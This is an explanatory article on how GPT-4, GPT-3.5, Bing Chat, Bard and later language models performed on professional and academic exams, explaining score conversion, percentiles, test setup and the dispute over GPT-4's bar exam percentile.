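# GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing Chat and Bard on professional and academic exams

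## The models, the chatbots and how exams are scored

Since late 2022, researchers and software companies have given chatbots exams meant for people, including the American bar exam, graduate school admission tests, physics and chemistry papers, and national university entrance exams. Exams are convenient because the questions, marking rules and results of thousands of human candidates already exist. The best-known result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. Both models have since been replaced, and researchers have disputed the "top 10%" figure. To judge such a claim, a reader has to know which system took the exam and how its right answers were converted into a rank among human test takers.

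### Models and chatbots

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that learn from a huge amount of text how to continue the text they are given. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), the post that announced public access to Google's chatbot, describes such a model as a prediction engine that builds a response one word at a time by choosing from words that are likely to come next.

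OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next word of documents from the web and from licensed collections, including both correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. OpenAI explained at the launch that a model at this stage needs careful prompting to get it to answer questions. The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of sample answers to steer the model towards the kind of reply a user wants. This stage made GPT-4 usable, but OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after it.

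A chatbot is a product built on a model. *Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems* (Plevris, Papazafeiropoulos and Jiménez Rios, 2023) describes ChatGPT as an app and GPT as what powers it. The company behind a chatbot adds instructions and settings, and sometimes tools such as web search. One model can therefore run two different chatbots, and a company can replace a chatbot's model without changing the chatbot's name. People often confused models, chatbots and the companies that made them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Digital Education* (Yazdani Motlagh, Khajavi and colleagues, 2023) lists Bard and Ernie among OpenAI's tools, though Google made Bard and the Chinese company Baidu makes Ernie. In the exam studies of 2023, "ChatGPT" without a version number usually means the free version, which ran GPT-3.5.

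| Chatbot | Model | In use from | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free version | GPT-3.5 | 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT, paid version | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT |
| Bing Chat | Early GPT-4, customised for search, plus web results | 7 February 2023 | Microsoft Copilot (15 November 2023) |
| Bard | LaMDA, light version | 21 March 2023 | |
| Bard | PaLM 2 | Shortly before 10 May 2023 | |
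| Bard | Gemini Pro | 6 December 2023 | Gemini (8 February 2024) |

OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT as a free research preview. It was released on 30 November, according to dos Santos (2023) in *Enhancing Physics Learning with ChatGPT, Bing Chat, and Bard as Agents-to-Think-With*. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023), but only paying subscribers could use it in ChatGPT. When Plevris and colleagues tested it that spring, subscribers paid $20 a month for 25 messages every three hours. At one question per message, a 200-question exam would have taken most of a day.

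Microsoft launched Bing Chat without naming its model, describing it only as a next-generation OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, in a post that the blogger John Gruber quoted on 7 February (Gruber, 2023). Five weeks later, on the day GPT-4 came out, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi confirmed in a post quoted by Neowin that Bing had been running GPT-4, "customized for search". Anyone who tested Bing Chat in February had therefore tested an early GPT-4 without knowing it. On some exams, Bing Chat still scored below GPT-4. Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in November (Microsoft, 2023).

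Google changed Bard's model twice without changing the chatbot's name. It began with a light version of its LaMDA model. Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* explained that a much smaller model needs less computing power and could serve more users. On 10 May, Hsiao (2023) wrote in *What's ahead for Bard* that Google had "recently" moved Bard to PaLM 2, but did not give the date. A Bard score from around the start of May 2023 could therefore come from either model. In December, Hsiao (2023) announced in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* that Bard would use a tuned version of Gemini Pro, at first for English text only. Google reported that Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 on six of eight benchmarks, but made no such comparison with GPT-4, which was by then nine months old. Two months later, Hsiao (2024) announced in *Bard becomes Gemini* that the chatbot would be called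 Gemini too.

None of these models is still close to the state of the art. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

### From right answers to a percentile

On a hypothetical 100-question exam, a chatbot answers 70 questions correctly, so its raw score is 70. The exam is a little harder than earlier versions, so the examiners convert that raw score to a scaled score of 150. On an easier version, a candidate might have needed 73 correct answers for the same scaled score.

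Of the thousand candidates, 660 scored lower than the chatbot, which puts it at the 66th percentile. But 400 of the thousand had failed the exam before, and 360 of these scored lower than the chatbot. Of the 600 first-time candidates, only 300 did, so the same 70 right answers put the chatbot at the 50th percentile in that group. The people against whom a percentile is computed are its reference group, and a percentile quoted without one can't be checked. Much of the argument about GPT-4's bar exam result is about which reference group to use.

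A percentile on the SAT, the American university admission test, also depends on the reference group. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* gives two percentiles for every score, one among all US students in the last two years of high school and one among those who took the test. A total of 1200 is at the 81st percentile of all students and the 75th of test takers. The difference can also go the other way, as a total of 800 is at the 14th percentile of all students and the 17th of test takers.

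People also calculate percentiles in slightly different ways. A percentile usually means the share of the group who scored lower, and College Board's *SAT Percentile Ranks* (2013) used it that way. The newer College Board tables count everyone at or below the score. If 20 of the thousand July candidates had also got exactly 70, the chatbot would move from the 66th to the 68th percentile on the newer count. The difference grows when an exam has only a few possible marks. Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, have five. About 15 percent of biology candidates get the top mark, so OpenAI could only place a top mark somewhere between the 85th and the 100th percentile.

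The conversion from raw to scaled scores matters most for the bar exam. The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which most American states use to license lawyers, has a maximum of 400 points. Half come from written work and half from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a paper of 200 multiple-choice questions. In *How is the MBE Scored?*, the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces the exam, describes the conversion, called equating. Statisticians compare the difficulty of each new paper with that of past ones and adjust the raw scores so that a given scaled score represents the same level of performance at every sitting. MBE scaled scores run from about 40 to 200. Because the adjustment depends on the particular paper, nobody can work out in advance how many correct answers a given scaled score will require. Researchers who give a chatbot practice questions get a raw score, and must estimate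 the scaled score and any percentile based on it.

A pass mark is a fixed line, and how many other people clear it makes no difference. In the invented exam, a pass mark of 145 would let the chatbot through whichever group it was compared with. For the UBE each jurisdiction draws its own line, and NCBE lists marks from 260 to 270. A total of 265 passes in Minnesota, where the mark is 260, and fails in New York, where it is 266. (The exam itself is on its way out: most jurisdictions are switching to a successor, the NextGen UBE, between July 2026 and July 2028.)

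At the other end of the scale is the score that blind guessing earns. With four options per question it is 25% on average, and with five options 20%. On 200 questions with four options each, a guesser can expect 50 right, and chance alone will usually keep the total between about 38 and 62. This makes middling scores less impressive than they look. Suppose a candidate knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. If the observed share of right answers is *p* and each question has *c* options, the share the candidate knows is

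$$k = \frac{p - 1/c}{1 - 1/c}$$

If candidates guess at random when they don't know the answer, a score of 50% corresponds to knowing a third of the answers when there are four options, and three-eighths when there are five. This is only a rough guide, because both people and models can often rule out an option or two.

### The test setup

The same model can get different scores on the same questions if the test setup changes. The setup is everything besides the model that can affect the result, including the prompt, which is the text the model receives. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples before the question to show the model the format and kind of answer the marker wants. OpenAI gave GPT-4 five examples for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

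The prompt can also ask the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. This helps because the model produces each word from the text so far, so it can build on steps it has already written. Plevris and colleagues cite an early test of ChatGPT on maths problems in which it failed about 20% of the time when it could explain its answer and 84% of the time when it had to give the answer alone.

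Differences in setup can affect a comparison of two models. In 2023, OpenAI reported scores of 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths. But it lists chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4 and ordinary five-example prompting for GPT-3.5, and it had included some of the benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's training data. These differences probably account for some of the 35-point gap, but the two scores alone don't show how much.

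Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The model assigns every possible next word a probability, and at temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives answer B a probability of 60% and answer C 40%, it will answer C four times in ten at a temperature of 1 and about three times in ten at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the chance of C. Developers using a model's programming interface can usually choose the temperature, but chatbot users have to take the company's setting.

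Chance makes the number of attempts matter too. Plevris and colleagues put 30 maths and logic questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard three times each, and collected 270 answers. One question asked for the solutions of *x*³ − 13*x*² + 50*x* − 56 = 0, which are 2, 4 and 7. GPT-3.5 got it right all three times, GPT-4 and Bard once each. Should GPT-4 get the mark? It does if the best attempt counts. It gets nothing if the majority counts, and a third of a mark on the average. With a single attempt, which is all that many studies made, the outcome would have been luck. (These are results from 2023, and no guide to what current models do with a cubic equation.)

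The model can also change between attempts. OpenAI updated GPT-4 automatically, and developers who wanted a fixed version had to specify it by name. At launch, OpenAI promised to support the first fixed version for only three months, until 14 June 2023. Studies are therefore hard to repeat if they report neither the version nor the date of testing.

GPT-4 could take images as input, and OpenAI ran its exams both with and without them, but it did not release the feature to the public at launch. Outside researchers in the spring of 2023 therefore had to leave out questions with figures or describe the figures in words. Leaving questions out changes the exam, and a good description may include some of the interpretation that the candidate was supposed to do.

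Web search also changes a test, because it can supply a recent fact or turn up the exam question itself with its solution. Finding the question this way closely resembles contamination, where the question was already in the training data. Bing Chat and Bard could search the web, while ChatGPT, when Plevris and colleagues tested it, relied on training data that ended in September 2021.

A computer can score multiple-choice answers against a key, but half of the UBE is written, and the score for that half depends on who marks it. The marker might be a trained examiner, one of the researchers or another language model; OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 was "surprisingly capable of checking its own work". Markers who know that a chatbot wrote an essay may score it more harshly or more generously. Unless they have also marked human essays from the same exam, there is little evidence that their 4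 out of 6 means the same as an official examiner's.

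## OpenAI's exam table for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

GPT-4's bar exam result is one of 34 rows in a table that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. The other rows include the LSAT (the admission test for American law schools), the SAT, 15 Advanced Placement (AP) exams, maths contests, programming problems and three theory tests for sommeliers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34, equally well on seven and worse on one. The scores are too old to show how well current models perform, but for more than a year rival developers published similar tables for their own models.

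### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used the most recent official past papers it could find publicly, or practice exams from study material it bought. For most multiple-choice sections, it had two papers, so its researchers adjusted their method on one and then ran the other once for the final score. Adjusting the method on the scored paper could have fitted it to those particular questions.

OpenAI used few-shot prompts for multiple-choice questions. The AP Art History prompt, for example, contained five questions, each with an explanation and an answer, followed by the question the model had to answer. The model then wrote its own explanation, at a temperature of 0.3, and chose a letter. For most GPT-4 runs, OpenAI's software took the letter from the explanation, but for GPT-3.5 it prompted the model for the letter in a separate step. OpenAI found this mismatch in its code after the tests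 and believed the effect was minimal, but gave no figures.

OpenAI did less preparation for written questions. Each model answered them once, at a temperature of 0.6. Human marking was slow, so OpenAI didn't try different prompts. For essays, it put a top-scoring graduate admission essay in the prompt so the model wouldn't answer too tersely. One or two outside contractors with experience marking such essays graded the results. OpenAI marked the more technical answers itself, following the official guidelines. It did not report how often the contractors agreed, or whether they knew that a model had written the essays.

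OpenAI then estimated overall scores from the two parts. For the SAT, it used a conversion chart from an official sample test, and for the AP exams, it used score calculators from a study website. It also scored each exam with and without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower score.

The GPT-4 scores in the table come from several versions of the model. The multiple-choice answers came from a version dated 1 March 2023, the written answers from an unfinished one dated 23 February, and the biology olympiad answers from one dated December 2022. An AP score for GPT-4 therefore often combines answers from two versions.

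### Where GPT-4 gained and where it did not

These rows show the range of results, with estimated percentiles in brackets.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (120 to 180) | 149 (40th) | 161 (83rd) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT Reading and Writing (200 to 800) | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) | 710 (93rd) |
| SAT Math (200 to 800) | 590 (70th) | 690 (89th) | 700 (89th) |
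| Biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP US History (1 to 5) | 4 (74th–89th) | 4 (74th–89th) | 5 (89th–100th) |
| AP English Language (1 to 5) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
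| AMC 10 (out of 150) | 36 (10th–19th) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12 (out of 150) | 30 (4th–8th) | 48 (19th–40th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

In three of the seven ties, the AP exams in art history, environmental science and psychology, GPT-4 could not improve on GPT-3.5 because GPT-3.5 already had the top mark. GPT-3.5 also left less room for improvement on the introductory sommelier test, where it got 80% and GPT-4 got 92%, than on the advanced one, where the scores were 46% and 77%.

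Both models got a 2 on each of the two AP English exams. GPT-4 answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in English Literature, but only 51% in English Language. Its essays probably lowered its English Literature mark, though this is a guess because OpenAI didn't publish separate essay marks. GPT-4 may also have done better than GPT-3.5 without reaching a 3, since a 2 in English Language covers the 14th to the 44th percentile.

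The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are American school maths contests. Each has 25 questions, with 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which introduced the Claude 3 models in March 2024. If the models answered every question, GPT-3.5 got six right on the AMC 10 and GPT-4 got five, so the only drop in score from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in OpenAI's table amounts to one question. Both models scored below the 37.5 points that a blank AMC 10 paper earns.

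The questions have five options, so someone guessing at random would average five right answers, or 30 points. Neither model's AMC 10 score is evidence that it could do the problems. GPT-3.5 also scored at the guessing level on the AMC 12. But GPT-4 scored 60 points on that exam, equivalent to ten right answers, which a guesser would reach less than 2% of the time.

Codeforces runs online programming contests and rates its users with the Elo system used in chess. OpenAI gave each model ten recent contests of about six problems, with ten attempts at each problem. It then simulated the model entering the same contest repeatedly until its rating settled, did this 100 times for each contest, and averaged the results. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulations, and the resulting ratings of zero lowered the average. On its best single contest, GPT-4 reached about 1,300 and GPT-3.5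 about 1,000.

GPT-4 did much better on easy programming exercises than on harder ones. On LeetCode, a practice site, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. GPT-3.5 solved 12 easy problems, 8 medium ones and no hard ones.

### Percentile gaps and score gaps

A percentile gap can look much larger or smaller than the score gap behind it. On the LSAT, GPT-4 scored 163 and GPT-3.5 scored 149, a difference of 14 points, or 23% of the 60-point scale. Because so many candidates score in that range, the percentile gap was 48 points. On SAT Math, GPT-4 scored 110 points more than GPT-3.5, or 18% of the scale, but gained only 19 percentile points because GPT-3.5 was already ahead of 70% of candidates.

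The AMC 12 is a more extreme case. GPT-4 got five more answers right than GPT-3.5, which put it around the 55th percentile rather than the 6th. These percentiles are rough because OpenAI had to use 2021 score distributions for the 2022 exams. On Codeforces, by contrast, GPT-4's rating was about 50% higher than GPT-3.5's, but the table lists both only as below the 5th percentile.

AP exams are marked from 1 to 5, so each mark covers a wide range of percentiles. OpenAI gave the whole range in its table but plotted only the low end in its chart, to avoid overstating GPT-4's rank. This makes subjects hard to compare. A 4 in Calculus BC appears at the 43rd percentile and a 4 in US Government at the 77th, because 41% of calculus candidates get a 5 and only 12% of government candidates do. The chart also doesn't show how uncertain the gains are. In calculus, GPT-3.5 got a 1 and GPT-4 got a 4, which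 looks like a gain of 43 percentile points but could be anywhere from 36 to 59.

### With and without images

GPT-4 scored higher with images than without them on seven of the 34 rows, lower on two and the same on the other 25. For written questions and the biology olympiad, OpenAI described every image in words and used the same score in both columns, so only the other multiple-choice questions could show a difference. In the version of those questions without images, OpenAI replaced each picture with a tag containing a meaningless filename, and on AP Statistics the models often replied that they couldn't answer without the graph.

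The clearest gains were 12 points on the AMC 12 and one mark each in AP Microeconomics and AP US History. The 2-point gain on the LSAT probably has little to do with images, since the exam tests reading and argument. Chance differences between two runs at a temperature of 0.3 could explain it.

GPT-3.5 couldn't take images, so the column for GPT-4 without images gives the fairer comparison between the two models. The gap there is a little smaller. GPT-4's gain is 100 points instead of 110 on SAT Math, and 18 instead of 30 on the AMC 12. GPT-4 no longer does worse on the AMC 10, because both models scored 36. Without images, GPT-4 did better on 24 rows, equally well on 10 and worse on none.

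### What caused the gap

Human feedback can't explain much of GPT-4's success on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to both the base model, which had only been pre-trained, and the version tuned with human feedback. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. The differences on individual exams were often larger, with the tuned model doing better on 13 and worse on 15. Tuning raised the LSAT score from 67% to 72%, for example, but lowered the AP Microeconomics score from 90% to 77%. With 28 fairly short exams, a few differences of that size can easily come from chance.

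OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pre-training. It did not extend this conclusion to written answers, because its prompts for them favoured a model that had learned to follow instructions. The test compared GPT-4 before and after tuning, but OpenAI published no matching figures for GPT-3.5, so the result doesn't directly explain why GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5.

Outsiders can't tell from the report why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. GPT-4 may have been a larger model, or it may have trained for longer or on better text. OpenAI said it did no training specifically for these exams, but having more textbooks in the pre-training data would still have helped, and readers can't check this from the report.

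OpenAI did publish one result about the effect of computation. From small training runs, it fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where *L* is the model's error in predicting the next word and *C* is the amount of computation. Using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. More computation therefore made the model better at predicting text. But OpenAI gave no exam scores for the small runs, so the curve can't show how much of the rise from 590 to 700 on SAT Math came from computation.

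### Other developers' exam tables

Anthropic announced a rival model, Claude 2, in July 2023. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) reports that the model got 76.5% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions right, against 73.0% for its predecessor, Claude 1.3. GPT-4 had scored 75.7% on that section, which would put it less than two questions behind Claude 2 on a 200-question paper. The post also gives some results from the GRE, the graduate admission test.

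In March 2024, Anthropic published OpenAI's scores beside those of the three Claude 3 models. Opus, the largest, scored 161 on the LSAT against GPT-4's 163, and 63 on the AMC 12 against GPT-4's 60. Neither difference shows which model was better, because the models were tested on different papers under different rules. Anthropic averaged the scores from three LSAT practice tests. For the AMC, it used the 2023 papers instead of the 2022 ones, sampled five answers to each question, and multiplied the share of right answers by 150. For GPT-4 on the AMC 10, it used the higher score of 36, from the run without images.

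The smaller Claude models' AMC results show how erratic these tests could be. Sonnet, the middle model, scored 27 on the AMC 12 and 24 on the AMC 10, both below the score expected from guessing. Haiku, the smallest, scored 48 and 54. Anthropic did not explain this, though it gave high variance as its reason for sampling five answers.

Meta's table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) is easier to use. Meta's researchers tested competing models themselves where they could, left out questions with images, and gave a margin of error for most scores. They reported the share of questions answered correctly, without percentiles.

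| Exam | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 54.3% ± 4.9 | 77.4% ± 4.1 | 80.0% ± 3.9 | 81.1% ± 3.8 |
| SAT Math | 77.3% ± 4.4 | 95.5% ± 2.2 | 95.8% ± 2.1 | 94.9% ± 2.3 |
| AP English Language | 77.4% ± 11.3 | 98.1% ± 3.7 | 90.6% ± 7.9 | 94.3% ± 6.2 |
| AP average | 70.2% ± 3.5 | 93.0% ± 2.0 | 92.2% ± 2.1 | 93.5% ± 1.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is clearly behind, but the other three are too close together to rank. All three got every question right in AP Biology and AP Psychology. In English Language, GPT-4o missed only about one question in fifty, which suggests that it has largely overcome the weakness behind its predecessor GPT-4's mark of 2, at least on questions with fixed answers. These figures don't cover essays, so they can't show whether GPT-4o would have got a 5.

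### After 2024

By mid-2024 most of these exams were too easy to distinguish between the leading models, and developers began to emphasise other tests. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, from June, highlights Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on graduate-level science questions, general knowledge and programming. That October, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* added a test in which the model uses a computer by looking at screenshots. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks, or 22% when allowed more steps, compared with 72% for people.

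Maths and programming contests remained useful tests for longer, because models still scored well below the maximum. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI tested it on the AIME, a 15-question qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-4o solved 12% and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. On Codeforces, GPT-4o was rated 808, at the 11th percentile, and o1 was rated 1,673, at the 89th. GPT-4's 2023 rating of 392 isn't directly comparable, because OpenAI followed the contest rules closely this time.

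System cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks, now give much more space to safety and practical work. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) focuses mainly on tests related to reducing harm. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) includes tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. In OpenAI's tests of o3, another 2025 model, it made up facts 33% of the time on questions about people, compared with 16% for o1.

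*Section 6*, an outside summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Anthropic tested the model in 2026 on fixing software bugs and reading scientific charts. Anthropic left out the results of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, because the training data included many of the images from textbooks and homework sites. That October, Anthropic (2026) summarised Claude Sonnet 5.5 by the work it does best, such as fixing bugs and creating documents and spreadsheets. These documents don't feature exam percentiles as prominently as OpenAI did when it introduced GPT-4.

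Outside researchers still use the exams. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models the official April 2025 LSAT, which was released after their training data ended. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered all 77 questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 76 (98.7%). In 2023, GPT-4 answered 72% of its LSAT questions correctly.

Kimi got its perfect score with the first prompt, but missed one question with one of the other two prompts and three with the other. DeepSeek-R1, a model from another Chinese company, missed one question with the first prompt and none with the other two, so Kimi's perfect score doesn't make it the best of the eight models. Over 1,037 older LSAT questions, Kimi got 97.2% and GPT-5 98.8%. Ku found that the choice of prompt made no meaningful difference to the leading models over this larger set, but working through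 the problem improved their accuracy. Switching off this step in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two models that allowed it, lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning.

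## GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam

*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored about 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam. That was enough to pass in every jurisdiction that used the exam, including Arizona, which then had the highest pass mark at 273. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues ran the exam rather than OpenAI, whose technical report thanks the legal software company Casetext and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford, for doing so. They released the paper in March 2023, and *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published it in April 2024.

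### The three parts of the exam

The UBE takes 12 hours over two days, with the written parts on the first day and the MBE on the second.

| Part | What candidates do | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

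Each essay question consists of about a page of facts followed by several questions, which candidates answer from their own knowledge of the law. One question from July 2022 concerns a trial for attempted murder. Candidates have to explain how the judge should rule on a detective's testimony about gangs, a photograph of the defendant's tattoo and the victim's account of the shooting.

The performance test gives candidates the law they need, in a small library of statutes and cases from a fictional jurisdiction, along with a file of documents such as interview notes and police reports. They use these to write something a new lawyer might have to produce, such as a memo to a partner. They have to follow the library even where it contradicts real law.

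The Uniform Bar Exam generally has no separate pass mark for each part, so a candidate can make up for weak essays with a strong MBE score. This helped GPT-4, which did better on multiple choice than on writing.

### The multiple-choice half

Katz and colleagues tested a preliminary version of GPT-4 on a practice exam of past MBE questions that NCBE sells, the first NCBE designed to resemble a full exam. They used zero-shot prompts, instructing the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices. In one version of the prompt, they also asked for a justification and a legal authority. They ran both versions three times at each of three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1), making 18 runs.

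GPT-4 answered an average of 75.7% of the questions correctly, or about 151 out of 200. An early version of ChatGPT got 49.2%, and text-davinci-003, an older GPT-3.5 model, got 45.1%. The gap is wider under the guessing formula from the first section, by which GPT-4 would have known about 68% of the answers and ChatGPT about 32%.

GPT-4's best subjects were contracts (88.1%) and evidence (85.2%), and its worst were civil procedure (61.1%) and torts (64.9%). The paper gives a human average of 68% and takes its human averages by subject from NCBE's study platform. People did better than GPT-4 in torts and constitutional law, but each subject has fewer than 30 questions, so GPT-4's 2.6-percentage-point shortfall in constitutional law amounts to less than one question. In torts, GPT-4 ranked the right answer last of four on about 15% of questions.

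### The written half

For the essays and performance tasks, the researchers used the July 2022 questions, which state bars had put online. They gave the models one subquestion at a time, reworded as a complete sentence, because both models then wrote more detailed answers. They also split up the performance tasks. Breaking up the work this way probably made the test easier, because a human candidate has to plan a whole answer and divide the time between its parts.

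The performance tasks were too long for the usual version of ChatGPT. Each was more than 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the model could take only 4,096. OpenAI gave the researchers access to a version that could take about twice that many.

Two co-authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked the answers on the six-point scale that most jurisdictions use, where 4 is generally a pass. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tasks, compared with 3.0 and 2.8 for ChatGPT. GPT-4's essay marks ranged from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence.

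The models differed mostly in legal detail. On the detective's testimony, GPT-4 listed all four conditions that the federal rules set for expert evidence. ChatGPT wrote a slightly longer answer but left one out, then discussed a loosely related rule outside the question's scope. GPT-4 also made serious mistakes. It couldn't work out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, and it misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult rule about how long people can control property into the future.

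| Part | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MBE | 116 | 157 |
| Essays | 60 | 84 |
| Performance tasks | 37 | 56 |
| Total | 213 | 297 |

OpenAI reported a score of 298 instead of 297. Katz and colleagues explain in a footnote that 297 is based on GPT-4's average MBE result, and that its best combination of prompt and settings would give 298 or more.

The written points look proportional to the marks, since 4.2 out of 6 is equivalent to 84 out of 120 or 56 out of 80. Real examiners instead scale the written scores so that their average and spread are about the same as on the MBE, which requires the other candidates' marks. The average MBE score in July is a little over 140, so giving GPT-4 140 written points for a mark of 4.2 in effect assumes that an average candidate would also have got about 4.2 from these markers. GPT-4 deserved more than 140 if the average candidate would have got a lower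 mark, such as 3.5, and less if the average would have been higher.

Casetext had a commercial interest in the result. Two of the four authors, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo, worked there, and Arredondo was a co-founder. LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported that the company had recently launched CoCounsel, a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4. The authors listed their affiliations, thanked OpenAI for its help and put their prompts and the model's answers online. The conflict matters more for the written answers, which the authors marked themselves, than for the MBE, which software marked against a key.

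### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI's report describes how it calculated most of its exam percentiles but not the one for the bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) checked the sources OpenAI cites for score distributions and found nothing about the UBE. Katz and colleagues mention percentiles only in a footnote, where they write that an unnamed chart from "a recent exam administration" would put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. Casetext's *Study on Impressive UBE Score by GPT-4* then put the score "in the 90th percentile".

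NCBE did not publish percentiles for the UBE. Illinois published them for its own, similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019, and candidates elsewhere used the Illinois charts as a rough guide. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th on the July 2018 chart. OpenAI's figure therefore probably comes from the February chart, although neither OpenAI nor Katz and colleagues identify the source.

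Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois, 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers took it in February 2021. Repeat takers also do worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed in Illinois, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and 282 in July. GPT-4 had also answered July essay questions, so there was no obvious reason to rank it against February candidates.

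July candidates also include repeat takers (about 23% nationally), who score 16 points lower than first-timers on the MBE. Martínez therefore separately estimated GPT-4's rank among first-timers and among first-timers who passed.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | MBE | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
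| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

OpenAI had described its percentiles as conservative. Among July candidates, GPT-4 still scored well above average overall, but its written score was slightly below the median. GPT-3.5's rank also fell, from the 10th percentile in OpenAI's estimate to the 2nd among first-time test takers. The gap between the models narrowed from 80 percentile points to 60.

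### The percentile calculation

There is no public list of first-time candidates' scores, so Martínez assumed that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The percentile of a score *x* is then the share of the curve below it:

$$P(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point a given number of standard deviations from the mean.

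NCBE data put first-timers' mean MBE score at 143.8. Because examiners scale the written half to match, Martínez doubled this to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He found the standard deviation by working backwards from the pass rate in New York, the jurisdiction with the most candidates. If the share of candidates below the pass mark is known, so is the number of standard deviations, *z*, between the pass mark and the mean:

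$$\sigma = \frac{x_{\text{pass}} - \mu}{z}$$

Martínez doesn't report the standard deviation, but his percentile table implies that it is about 35. With that spread, about 27% of first-time takers would fail at New York's pass mark of 266.

GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.30 standard deviations, and about 62% of the curve lies below that point. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is 0.50 standard deviations below the mean, so it removes about 31% of candidates. GPT-4's percentile among the rest is

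$$\frac{0.617 - 0.308}{1 - 0.308} \approx 0.45$$

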